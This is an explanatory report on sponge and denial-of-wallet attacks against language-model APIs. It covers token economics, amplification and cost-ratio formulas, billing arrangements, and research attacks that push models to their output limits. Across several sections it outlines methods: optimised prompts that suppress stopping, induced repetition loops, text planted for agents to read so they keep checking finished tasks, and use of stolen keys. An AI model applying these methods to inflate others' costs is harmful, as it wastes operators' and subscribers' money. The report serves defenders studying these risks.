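# Sponge attacks and denial of wallet against language-model APIs: how they raise costs, who pays, and why they are hard to detect

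## What a token costs to produce, and where sponge attacks came from

A sponge attack is an input built to maximise the time, energy or tokens a model uses to process it. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's usage-based bill, even if the service stays available. The two often go together in attacks on large language models, because longer inputs and outputs take more computation and companies charge for access by the amount of text in both. An attacker can mount either attack without breaking into anything, by sending ordinary-looking requests or planting a passage where a model will process it.

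Language-model providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. A customer's program sends text to a provider's application programming interface (API) and gets text back, and the customer pays for tokens in both directions. Following one request through a server shows how an attacker can inflate that bill or the provider's own hardware and electricity costs.

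### How a server answers a request

A program called a tokenizer splits the incoming text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually takes one token and a rare or misspelt one takes several, so two prompts with the same number of letters can have quite different token counts.

The server then runs the whole input through the model at once, a step called prefill. Most language models are transformers, which relate each token to the ones before it through an operation called attention. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a "key" and a "value", which it uses when processing later tokens. The server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. On an idle machine, prefill accounts for most of the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before an answer begins to appear.

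The model generates the answer one token at a time, in the phase called decode. At each step, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the server picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the context. The length of the answer is not fixed in advance. Decode stops when the server picks the end-of-sequence token, a special token that has its own probability at every step, or when the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens that the caller or the provider allows. An input that keeps the end-of-sequence token improbable therefore keeps the server generating tokens, up to the cap.

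Reasoning models add to decode by generating tokens to work through the problem before they answer. The user may never see these reasoning tokens, but providers usually bill them as output. In an agent loop, a model repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads the results until it determines that the task is done. Each round typically sends the accumulated transcript back to the model as input. If each of 20 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the final transcript holds 40,000 tokens, but the model has taken in a total of 420,000 because every round's tokens are sent again in each later round.

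### The per-token formula and what it leaves out

The simplest way to price a request is to count its tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write the provider's cost as

cost ≈ κ (L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where L_in is the number of input tokens, L_rp the number of reasoning tokens, L_out the number of tokens in the final answer, and κ the effective cost of one token in computation, memory and energy. A server knows L_in when the request arrives. It learns the other two only by doing the work.

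The formula is a first approximation because it treats κ as a constant, although κ varies. During prefill, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the attention work grows with the square of the input length, L_in. Liu and colleagues give the leading terms of prefill as L_in²·d + L_in·d², where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. The L_in·d² term comes from the layers that process each token separately. It dominates for short prompts, so computation grows roughly in proportion to length. When the input is long compared with d, the L_in²·d term is larger, and computation grows roughly with the square of the length.

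Decode has the same structure, with leading terms n·L_in·d + n²·d + n·d², where n is the total number of reasoning and answer tokens. The n² arises because the KV cache grows with each generated token, so the thousandth new token attends to the prompt and the 999 generated tokens before it. On real hardware, memory reads slow decode more than arithmetic does, because the server has to fetch the whole cache for every new token. The time per token therefore rises roughly in proportion to the total context.

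During decode, the server reads the cached entries each time it writes a token, and each new token adds one entry. With a 100-token prompt, a 1,000-token answer requires about 600,000 entry reads in total, while a 10,000-token answer requires about 51 million, or 85 times as many for an answer ten times longer. The total work grows by less than that because the work in the other layers rises only tenfold, and the balance depends on the model and the hardware. Still, a token count understates the cost of serving the longest requests, which sponge attacks are designed to produce.

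The two phases also explain why providers usually charge more for output than for input. In prefill, the server fetches the model's weights from memory once and applies them to all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it has to fetch them again for each new token, although it can share each fetch among several users' requests by running them together. Generating a token therefore ties up the hardware for longer than reading one. Providers charge even less for cached input. When a prompt opens with the same text as a recent one, such as a long set of standing instructions, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and skip that part of prefill. It still has to hold them in memory and read them during decode, so caching saves only part of the work.

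### Four overlapping names

An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable, typically by overwhelming it with traffic. In September 1996 an attacker brought down Panix, an early internet provider in New York, for several days with a flood of connection requests. Each request was trivial and the damage came from their number, so the standard defences limit the rate of requests or filter them by source.

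A sponge attack increases the computation needed for a single request. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, sent Microsoft's Azure translation service 50-character inputs, one at a time, and raised its response time from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds. A limit on requests per minute would not have stopped them. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, also attribute the attacker's leverage to extra work per request, and note that the request itself can be well formed and of normal size. They exclude floods, oversized inputs and naturally hard problems because these raise the load without a mismatch between a request's apparent size and the work it requires.

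"Denial of wallet" describes the financial damage an attack does, whatever its method. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, imagine a company that wants to hold back a startup whose product runs on pay-per-use computing. The company uses a program to call the startup's service at a modest rate for a long time. The service never slows down. No single call has to cost more than a customer's would, so the attack doesn't need sponge inputs. The startup pays for usage that brings in no revenue and may even expand because of it.

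"Token bomb" is an informal name for a small input that makes a model use a very large number of tokens. The name fits the prompts that Liu and colleagues generated, which were at most 256 tokens long but drew an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens from the reasoning models tested. Such prompts are sponge attacks by design, but whether they are also denial of wallet depends on the billing. If an attacker sends one through a company's public chatbot to an API that charges by the token, the company pays for the tokens. Liu and colleagues are most concerned about prompts sent from a flat-rate subscription, which raise the model provider's costs while the subscriber's fee stays the same.

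### Measuring amplification

Headline figures for these attacks run from a few per cent to several thousandfold, and much of that spread comes from the choice of denominator. Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

AF = M(attack input) ÷ median of M over matched honest inputs

where M can be generated tokens, running time, energy or some other measure of work. Almost everything hangs on the word "matched". The honest inputs must run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and the same number of simultaneous requests, and they must come from the same category of task and a comparable band of length. The experimenter has to choose them without looking at the quantity under attack. Picking honest requests because their answers were about as long as the attack's would let the attack set its own baseline. Where the attacker has altered an existing honest request, the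 original serves as the comparison.

Gu and colleagues give warnings that apply to many published results. Producing ten times as many tokens doesn't necessarily take ten times as long, because memory traffic or request batching may limit speed. Timing one attack input fifty times measures the noise in the timing, but provides little evidence of how the attack performs in general. If the baseline for normal requests is close to zero, a huge ratio may simply reflect that small baseline, so papers should report the absolute figures alongside the ratio.

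Many papers use a similar name for a different measure, the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. *ReasoningBomb* reports both measures for the same attack. Its outputs were 286.7 times as long as its prompts, averaged over all samples, but only six to seven times as long as the outputs from ordinary queries. The two figures differ so much because reasoning models give long responses to short questions even when nobody is attacking them. The attack produced an average of 18,759 output tokens across all the models, which implies about 3,000 for an ordinary query. An ordinary 60-token question with a response of that length already has an output-to-input ratio of 50.

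That measure can also rise when the attacker finds a shorter wording, even if the work stays the same. It is somewhat useful because it shows how much an attacker gets for each token sent, and short prompts easily pass limits on input size. The figure of six to seven shows how much worse an attack is than normal traffic. Neither figure is the cost ratio, which is the victim's extra spending divided by the attacker's spending and requires prices to calculate.

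### Older attacks on the worst case

The idea behind sponge attacks predates machine learning. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) noted that programmers choose data structures for their average speed. A hash table, for example, uses a quick calculation on each item's name to assign it to one of many buckets, so finding an item normally takes the same short time however many items the table holds. If every item lands in one bucket, the program has to search through all of them each time, and inserting n items takes work proportional to n². The chance of this is negligible with random data, but an attacker who knows the calculation can choose names that all land in the same bucket.

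Crosby and Wallach attacked several widely used programs this way. An interpreter for the programming language Perl took almost two hours to process a list of strings chosen to collide in its hash table, compared with two seconds for a list aimed at a different version of Perl. A server running the intrusion detector Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic after six minutes of an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. The web cache Squid slowed much less, taking 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to process some 143,000 addresses, a delay of under two milliseconds each. Programs with built-in limits were also less affected. The web server Apache accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for the quadratic growth in processing time to matter.

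Developers could also fix hash tables by using a family of hash functions whose collisions an attacker cannot predict. Language models have no equivalent fix. A hash table's slow path is useful to no one, but honest customers often pay for long answers and long reasoning.

### Denial of wallet in serverless computing

The financial version of the attack grew out of cloud computing, where a customer rents capacity that expands automatically with demand. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2008 and the phrase "economic denial of sustainability", which described attackers exploiting that automatic expansion to inflate a victim's costs. The threat became more acute after 2014, when Amazon introduced Lambda, a service that runs single functions on demand and charges for the time each one takes. Such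 "serverless" systems might process a flood of requests that would once have taken a website offline, and bill the customer for it.

Kelly and colleagues published the first academic analysis of denial of wallet. They defined it as deliberately invoking serverless functions, continually and in large numbers, until the bill exhausts the victim's finances. An attacker can raise that bill by calling functions more often or by making each call run longer, and the second method is the serverless counterpart of a sponge attack. They also described slow "leech" programs, which call a service indefinitely at a rate that reasonable limits would allow. The attacker does not need to hurry because money, unlike bandwidth, does not replenish itself from one second to the next. They noted that timeouts and throttling cap the bill but can turn denial of wallet into ordinary denial of service, because honest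 users hit the same limits. This trade-off also applies to language models.

Most of the evidence came from simulations. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues found only ten studies that met their criteria for review, and still described detailed reports of real attacks as scarce. They attributed this partly to companies not disclosing attacks and partly to victims not recognising them when the traffic looks legitimate. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that such attacks were rare, and the literature they reviewed did not contain enough evidence to tell which was right.

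### The original sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues applied the worst-case idea to neural networks. They asked whether inputs of the same size could make a model use very different amounts of energy. To find energy-intensive inputs, they used an evolutionary procedure that kept the most intensive candidates from each generation and recombined them. They tested attackers with three levels of access: one who knew the model's internals, one who could only send queries and measure time or energy, and a "blind" attacker who could neither query the model nor take measurements, and had to reuse inputs found on another model.

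Language models were far more exposed to sponge attacks than image classifiers. In one English-to-German translation system, 15-character inputs found by the attack's search used about 31 times as much energy on a graphics processor as natural text of the same size. Random characters used only 1.4 times as much, so most of the increase came from the search. On image classifiers, the energy increase was only 1% to 3%, because an image model shrinks or crops every picture to a fixed size and performs nearly the same operations on it.

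"Sponge Examples" attributes the effect on text to several causes that compound. Unfamiliar strings break into more tokens. A single mistyped letter took one 16-letter word from four tokens to seven. The search also found inputs that led to long outputs, and each output step has to process everything before it. The results by task broadly fit this account. On a test of grammatical judgement, which requires only a verdict, energy use roughly doubled at 50 characters. But a pronoun-resolution test on the same model reached an almost 27-fold increase, so long outputs cannot be the only cause.

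The results depended heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Blind attackers, who reused inputs from one translation system on others, got increases of roughly two to three times, far below what the attacker with full knowledge achieved. In the Azure experiment, an intermediate case, the attacker had no inside knowledge but could send unlimited queries. It produced the paper's best-known number, a 6,000-fold slowdown. That ratio deserves some caution by the standards Gu and colleagues later set out. It compares the slowest response found with an average of about one millisecond for natural text, and the experiments and testing took around 200,000 paid queries. Still, six seconds to translate 50 characters is striking, and the translations ran to thousands of characters.

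As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the resources that legitimate inputs use before deployment, then cutting off any request that exceeds a threshold. The output cap on a current API works in much the same way. A threshold suits a translation model, because a reasonable output is about as long as the input. But a general-purpose model may have to produce one word for one customer and a whole program for the next, and any threshold high enough to allow the program also lets an attacker generate an output of that length.

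### Recognition as a security risk

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software weaknesses many developers use as checklists, ranked the problem tenth in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers any application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". It lists denial of wallet and resource-intensive queries as separate items and cites the sponge paper. It also includes copying a model by querying it many times, which OWASP groups with these attacks because the same missing limits make both possible.

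The entry rose to sixth place in the 2026 edition. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the new text shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, lists reasoning models and chains of tools as the main multipliers, and treats request limits as insufficient by themselves. The ranking gives three quarters of its weight to a vote of practitioners and the rest to 7,714 recorded incidents, so the higher place is better evidence of practitioners' concern than of how often these attacks happen.

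## Who pays for the extra tokens

A sponge attack costs its victim more than it costs the attacker only if someone other than the attacker pays for the tokens, or if the attacker pays less for them than they cost to produce. The same prompt sent to the same model can empty a startup's account, use some of a provider's computing time, or merely increase the sender's own bill. Research on these attacks seldom establishes which will happen. Gu and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed report how much an attack multiplies the victim's work but not what the attacker spent.

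### The cost ratio

For a campaign of N attempts, the ratio of the victim's extra spending to the attacker's is

cost ratio = (N · p · v) ÷ (D + A + N · a)

where p is the share of attempts that work, v the extra money a successful attempt costs the victim, D the attacker's one-time development cost, A the cost of any accounts the attacker needs, and a the average price the attacker pays per attempt. Above one, the victim loses more than the attacker spends.

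The formula follows the accounting rules that Gu and colleagues propose. The denominator includes failed attempts because the attacker pays for them too. The numerator includes only the spending that the attack adds, not the normal cost of running the service. Both must be in the same unit, usually money. For simplicity, the formula leaves out what a failed attempt costs the victim, which is typically the price of one ordinary answer.

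The extra expense depends on whether the request would have happened anyway. An attacker who sends a prompt to a company's chatbot adds the full price of that request to the company's bill. An attacker who plants a passage in a document that an agent was already going to read adds only the difference in price between a long run and an ordinary one.

Developing an attack can account for most of the cost of a small campaign and almost none of the cost of a large one. The paid queries behind the Azure result in "Sponge Examples" were expensive for one slow translation, but would be a negligible cost per use if the attacker could reuse the result indefinitely. When an attacker searches for prompts to use against a language model by running each candidate, every improvement makes the next test slower and more expensive. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training a small network to predict the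 length of a model's reasoning from its internal state. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and the attacker pays for the training only once.

### A priced example

Suppose a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A request with a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs $0.0135. If the model generates 32,000 tokens in response to the same prompt, the request costs $0.801, of which the prompt accounts for only $0.001. The long request is about 59 times as expensive as the short one. At list price, 25 long requests would use up a $20 monthly fee, compared with nearly 1,500 short ones.

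Some published prices in late 2026 are higher than these figures, and others are lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 and $20, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, at a hundredth of those prices. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may cost less to use, since OpenAI promises greater efficiency at lower cost in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

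| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 32,000-token answer | 500-token answer | Long requests needed to use up $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $5 / $25 | $0.801 | $0.0135 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $0.641 | $0.0108 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.282 | $0.0216 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.602 | $0.0270 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.016 | $0.00027 | 1,249 |

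The long request costs 59 times as much as the short one in every row, because output costs five times as much as input for all these models. Moving to a cheaper model reduces the loss in dollars but not the amplification. Prices also change quickly. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. Google's price for Carbon doubled on 1 December 2026 when a promotional credit ended, which doubled the cost of the same attack for companies using the model.

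The factor of 59 applies to a service that normally gives short answers but allows very long ones. Against the models in *ReasoningBomb*, whose ordinary answers were already long, an attack costs only about six times as much as a normal query. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the output cap, the amplification factor approaches the cap divided by the ordinary answer length. The factor therefore depends on the operator's settings as much as on the attacker's skill. The cap can be very high; Gemini 4 can generate up to a million tokens in one completion, which would cost $20 on Carbon.

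A provider's own cost for these tokens is probably well below the list price. Providers don't usually publish that cost, but OpenAI and Google both sell the models in the table in a half-price tier, and Anthropic halves the price of Claude Mythos 5.1 when customers submit work in batches. A company would be unlikely to keep selling at half price if every such sale lost money. This evidence is only suggestive, because work that can wait can run on hardware that would otherwise be idle, so it costs less to serve. If the true cost is half the list price, a $20 subscriber has to send 50 of the illustrative long requests, instead of 25, before the provider loses money.

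### Five billing arrangements

A hypothetical campaign shows how much billing matters. The attacker spends $500 on development and makes 10,000 attempts, 80% of which produce a 32,000-token response. The provider charges the illustrative prices, and its serving costs are half of what it charges.

| Attacker | Victim | Who pays for the tokens | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered API customer | Provider | The attacker | 0.46 |
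| Visitor to an application | The application's operator | The operator | 13 |
| Free user or flat-rate subscriber | Provider | Provider, less any fees | 6.4 if accounts cost nothing, 1.3 with 100 accounts at $20 each |
| Author of a text that agents read | The agent's user or operator | Whoever runs the agent | 13 with 10,000 readings, 0.13 with 100 |
| Thief using another customer's key | The key's owner | The owner, unless the provider waives the bill | Above one if the key costs less than the bill |

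Amplification is the same in every case, apart from the small deduction for planted text, but the cost ratio varies by a factor of a hundred.

### A metered customer

An attacker with an ordinary API account pays list price for every token. In the example, the attacker pays $6,435 on top of the development cost, while the provider spends about $3,200 on the successful requests and keeps the rest. Even if the provider made no profit on its tokens, it would still end up slightly ahead of the attacker, because development costs and failed attempts lower the ratio to 0.92.

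One objection is that attackers who pay per token mostly harm themselves, and Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend it from money to delay in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran an eight-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card and sent it normal requests mixed with attack requests that produced very long outputs. When attacks made up between half and three quarters of the traffic, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Modern servers admit a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes, so a long answer occupies one place without holding up the queue. Wang and colleagues call most such attacks "largely self-inflicted" and add that an attacker who pays per token has reason to attack only if the damage exceeds the cost.

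The objection holds when the price covers the cost of serving the tokens and the server has memory to spare. Wang and colleagues removed the spare memory by filling a server's KV cache and holding it near its limit. This severely delayed other users and cost 30% to 40% less than existing attacks. The attacker still pays for the tokens, and the provider may still profit from them, but other customers wait longer. The cost ratio doesn't include that delay unless someone assigns it a monetary value.

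Prices don't always cover the provider's costs, either. Google Cloud generally charges only for requests that succeed, so it could be left with the computing cost of a request that timed out. Since 13 November 2026 it has charged for the retrievable tokens of any completion longer than 32,000 tokens, even if the request later times out. This makes long failed requests expensive for attackers who pay by usage, but honest customers now have to pay for them too. Prices may also fall short for very long contexts, because the cost per token rises with length. OpenAI covers some of that increase by doubling the input price and raising the output price by half for long-context requests to GPT-6 Astra.

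An attacker who cares more about the damage than the expense may still attack when the ratio is below one. Gu and colleagues give the example of an attacker willing to spend heavily to delay a single action by a vehicle. But if a provider profits from every token, just buying more tokens is a poor way to harm it financially.

### A visitor to someone else's application

The objection does not hold when the metered customer is the victim. A company that puts a chatbot on its website pays the model provider for every visitor's tokens, and the visitor pays nothing. In the example, the operator loses $6,408 to an attacker who spent $500 developing the attack. The operator's losses match that $500 after about 780 attempts. A ready-made prompt removes most of the development cost, so fewer attempts are needed to match it.

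The model provider earns its normal margin on the attack requests, so it has less reason to stop this traffic than traffic it has to pay for itself. However, it loses future revenue if the bills ruin the customer.

A paying customer can exploit the same gap if the fee doesn't rise with use. Many companies that sell business software by subscription now include agents that carry out tasks for the customer. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who subscribes to such a service and makes its agent keep checking that a finished task is complete. The software company pays for every check, while the customer's fee stays the same. In one test, the agent made 200 tool calls, instead of five, before it reached the experiment's limit. In the most extreme case, the number of API requests rose almost 94-fold.

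All of their attacks also completed the original task, which matters for companies that charge by results. Yu and colleagues note that a software company shouldn't charge for a task its agent fails, but still has to pay for the tokens the agent used. Under this pricing, a successful task brings in one fee whether the agent made five calls or 200.

A 40-fold rise in calls may not raise the bill 40-fold. Later calls are larger because they resend the transcript, but providers discount the repeated part if it is still in the cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2 instead of $8. The 20-round run in the earlier example has 420,000 input tokens, of which 40,000 are new. That input would cost $3.36 without caching and around $0.40 with it, excluding any surcharge for storing the cache. Call counts can therefore show that an attack of this kind works, but they are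 a poor measure of what it costs the operator.

### A free user or a subscriber

ChatGPT and similar services charge many of their users a fixed monthly fee, or nothing. An attacker on such a plan pays nothing extra for another long request, and the provider bears almost all of its cost. To show how sensitive providers are to small changes in flat-rate use, Liu and colleagues cite a public remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users' politeness to ChatGPT had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". The remark was offhand and is no substitute for financial accounts, but it concerned only a few extra words from users who meant no harm.

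The attacker spends mostly on accounts, because each account's usage is limited. In the example, 100 subscribers each send 100 requests in a month. The provider spends about $3,200 on the successful requests, and the attacker spends $2,500, mostly on fees that go to the provider. Despite the 59-fold amplification, the provider spends only 1.3 times as much as the attacker. With free accounts, the ratio rises to 6.4, though it is somewhat lower in practice because creating accounts in bulk takes time and often requires phone numbers.

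Usage limits cap how much a subscriber can cost the provider. If a plan lets a subscriber use tokens worth k times the fee at list price, and the provider's cost is a fraction c of list price, the provider spends at most k · c dollars for each dollar it collects. For a $20 plan that allows $80 of use, with costs at half the list price, k · c is two. The provider's actual cost per dollar the attacker spends is lower once failed attempts and development are counted. If k · c is less than one, no subscriber can cost the provider more than the fee, whatever prompts they choose.

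Honest subscribers can also use more than their fee covers. At the illustrative prices, an ordinary reasoning query with 3,000 output tokens costs about $0.076, so nine a day use up $20 in a month at list price. Flat-rate plans work because most people use less than they pay for, and their fees cover those who use more. Those fees also cover an attacker's usage, which the provider cannot tell from a very heavy user's by the bill alone.

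### An author whose text an agent reads

An attacker can also plant text that causes the extra work in material a model will later process. Gu and colleagues list documents, retrieval collections, tool descriptions and messages between agents among the channels for these attacks. The attacker never sends a request to the model, needs no account with its provider and may not know who will pay. If the agent that reads the text runs on a company's API key, the provider bills the company, while an agent on a flat-rate plan uses up the subscriber's allowance or the provider's hardware time.

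The attacker pays once to create and publish the text, and nothing more when an agent reads it, but doesn't control how many agents will. In the example, each successful reading adds $0.7875 in charges, which is the cost of the long request minus the cost of the ordinary request that would have been made anyway. The attack needs nearly 800 readings before the added charges match its $500 development cost. An obscure web page may never get that many, while a widely used tool description could pass that number in hours. The ratio of added charges to the attacker's spending can therefore be anywhere from zero to well above what a direct attacker achieves.

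### A thief with another customer's key

An API key is a string of characters that identifies the account to charge, and anyone who has it can spend the owner's money. A thief who finds one in published code pays nothing for the tokens, so the cost ratio is high whatever the prompt. Long outputs still run up the bill faster. Reaching the $6,408 in the example takes 8,000 long requests, or about 475,000 ordinary ones. Thieves usually want the tokens for their own use or for resale, in which case the owner's loss is a side effect and the traffic is probably normal work.

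The person holding the key chooses the model, unless the owner has restricted which models the key can use. Within OpenAI's GPT-6 range, an output token from the most expensive model costs 100 times as much as one from the cheapest.

### How providers have changed flat-rate plans

Providers spent 2025 and 2026 narrowing the gap between what subscribers pay and what they can use, which they had reason to do even without attackers. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid Claude plans in the summer of 2025, it said one user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models on a $200 plan. At list prices that puts k at 50 or more, so the provider would have broken even on the account only if its costs were below a fiftieth of list price. Around the same time, the code editor Cursor replaced a monthly quota of requests with a dollar allowance that users spent at API prices.

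That second change removes the feature that makes sponge attacks attractive on a subscription. If a plan counts requests, a 32,000-token answer uses no more of the quota than a 500-token one. If it deducts the API price, the long answer uses 59 times as much. Liu and colleagues assumed that an attacker's main limits are requests and subscription tiers, not tokens, but this is becoming less true of coding plans. *The allowance wall* (2026), a collection of subscribers' complaints by the plan-comparison site TokenPlans, found the most anger about plans that deducted API prices from a dollar allowance. One subscriber to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reported that two responses at the highest reasoning setting had used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more. A Cursor subscriber paying $200 a month said that one small task had used about a fifth of the quota. Forum complaints are a poor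 guide to typical use, but these show how quickly long reasoning can exhaust a dollar allowance even without an attacker.

A monthly usage allowance moves the risk from the provider to the subscriber. If text planted by an attacker sends a subscriber's coding agent into a long run, the run counts against the subscriber's allowance, and the provider loses little.

OpenAI has tightened its limits in several ways. It merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, which annoyed the subscribers in TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* takes its title from a ChatGPT Plus user's reaction to the new limits. In November 2026 OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) reported that users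 now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that OpenAI gave no figures for the error. An undercounting meter raises k without anyone deciding to, so a provider has to count usage correctly for a limit to protect it. For some business customers, OpenAI has dropped the flat rate for model use altogether. Its token-based rates for ChatGPT Enterprise match its API prices for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

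Anthropic has started to treat accounts differently depending on how well it knows the customer. In October 2026 it dropped the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept the weekly allowances on its $100 and $200 plans, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Newer accounts can remain under the five-hour cap. An attacker who opens accounts in bulk gets capped accounts, and has to buy more of them or wait longer to do the same damage.

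Free use has become scarcer too. Google ended free API access to its Pro models in April 2026. In November, Microsoft began limiting Copilot Chat for employees without a full Copilot licence. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* that Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds, that they can change during the day, and that a customer's administrators can't see or adjust them. Hidden limits make it harder for an attacker to stay just below them, but they also mean that legitimate users can't predict when the assistant will stop working. Microsoft had meanwhile postponed making usage-based billing the default, for at least the second time, after companies that resell its software objected.

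## Requests that make a model write to its length limit

An account with tight limits can still send expensive requests if each one leads to a very long answer. The length depends on when the server picks the end-of-sequence token, and the probability of that token depends on everything in the context, including the wording of the request.

### The probability of stopping

Suppose the end-of-sequence token has the same probability p at every step. The chance that the answer is still going after r tokens is (1 − p)^r, and adding up those chances for every r gives an expected length of 1/p. A probability of 0.002 gives an average of 500 tokens, and 0.00002 gives 50,000. An output cap of B tokens cuts the sum off after B terms:

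expected length = (1 − (1 − p)^B) ÷ p

| Output cap | Average honest answer (p = 0.002) | Average attack answer (p = 0.00002) | Amplification factor | Attack answers that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 436 | 1,014 | 2.3 | 98% |
| 4,096 | 500 | 3,933 | 7.9 | 92% |
| 16,384 | 500 | 13,970 | 28 | 72% |
| None | 500 | 50,000 | 100 | – |

In every row, the attack makes the model a hundred times less likely to stop, but under a cap of 1,024 tokens it only slightly more than doubles the output. Once nearly every attack answer reaches the cap, a stronger attack would hardly increase the output further.

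In a real model, p, the probability of picking the end token, varies from step to step. It is usually tiny in the middle of a sentence and jumps when the answer seems complete. An attack has to keep p low at every point where the model might stop, because the output ends the first time the server picks that token. For an even chance of reaching 16,384 tokens, p has to average about 0.00004 or less.

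Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, show that the logarithm of the stopping probability splits exactly into two terms:

log p = Δ − H

Δ is the model's raw score for the end-of-sequence token minus the probability-weighted average score of all tokens. H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens. An attack can therefore lower the end-of-sequence token's score relative to the others, or make the model less certain about the next token.

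### Text optimised to prevent stopping

In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024), Dong, Zhang and colleagues searched for text that lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position. They had full access to each model's parameters, so they could calculate how changes to the prompt would affect that probability. The resulting 32-token prompts don't have to make sense to a reader.

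The Engorgio paper tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, all now several generations old. It compared its attack prompts with 100 ordinary prompts from two public collections. With output capped at 1,024 tokens, the chat model Samantha averaged 232 tokens on ordinary prompts and 944 on Engorgio prompts, about four times as many. With a cap of 4,096, its averages were 314 and 3,952, a factor of 12.6. LLaMA-2-7B reached the 1,024-token cap on every attack, but its answers to ordinary prompts already averaged 819 tokens, so the factor was only 1.25.

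The attack worked less often when the server picked tokens more randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and raising it makes improbable tokens more likely, including the one that ends the answer. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of the StableLM model's answers to the attack reached the cap, compared with 33% at 0.7.

Engorgio did much worse in a later test by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025). In *LoopLLM*, they report that it succeeded 10% of the time or less on each of 12 open chat models. They suspected that the cause was the chat template, which surrounds the user's text and marks where the model's answer begins. Without the template, Engorgio succeeded 82% of the time on one model and 74% on another, although ordinary prompts also reached the length limit 54% and 26% of the time on those models. But Dong and colleagues had also used templates for their chat models, so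 the template is probably not the whole explanation.

### Induced repetition

LoopLLM, Li and colleagues' own attack, makes a model repeat itself. Each repetition makes another more likely, until the repeated tokens take up almost all the probability and leave very little for stopping. The low entropy (H) in such a loop would by itself make stopping more likely, but the end-of-sequence token's score falls so far below those of the repeated tokens that the effect of Δ outweighs that of H.

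LoopLLM adds a short, optimised piece of text to an ordinary request to make the model start repeating itself. It targets the model's answer because a few repetitions there were enough to start a loop, while repetition in the user's message had little effect on chat models. Like Engorgio, it needs full access to a model while the attacker develops the text.

The 12 open models had between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the baseline was again 100 ordinary prompts from public collections. Llama 2 13B's output rose from an average of 298 tokens to 7,439, a factor of 25, under a cap of 8,192. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached its cap in every trial, but its output grew only 3.5-fold because Li and colleagues had capped it at 1,024 tokens.

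They also developed attack text on two Llama 3 models and sent it to commercial models whose internals they couldn't see, with an output cap of 2,048 tokens. The reported success rates were 43% on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt counted as a success if at least three of its 16 trials reached the cap, so these rates can overstate how often the attack worked. Average output length is a better guide to cost. It rose from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3, a factor of 2.7, and from 437 to 894 on Gemini, a factor of 2.0.

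### Ordinary requests for very long answers

An attacker may not need optimised text. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of plain-language request, including demands for a very large number of items, the full text of a long public-domain work, and every step of a lengthy calculation. Because a model has learned to finish lists, the task itself keeps the probability of stopping low while the list is incomplete.

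Feiglin and colleagues assumed an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six small open models, capping answers at 5,000 tokens. Each model answered 100 test requests of each kind four times, and the baseline was 100 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. All nine models wrote longer answers to the test requests than to the baseline prompts, which rarely reached the cap. The test requests that reached it most often either specified an extreme length or asked for material that takes unusually many tokens to write.

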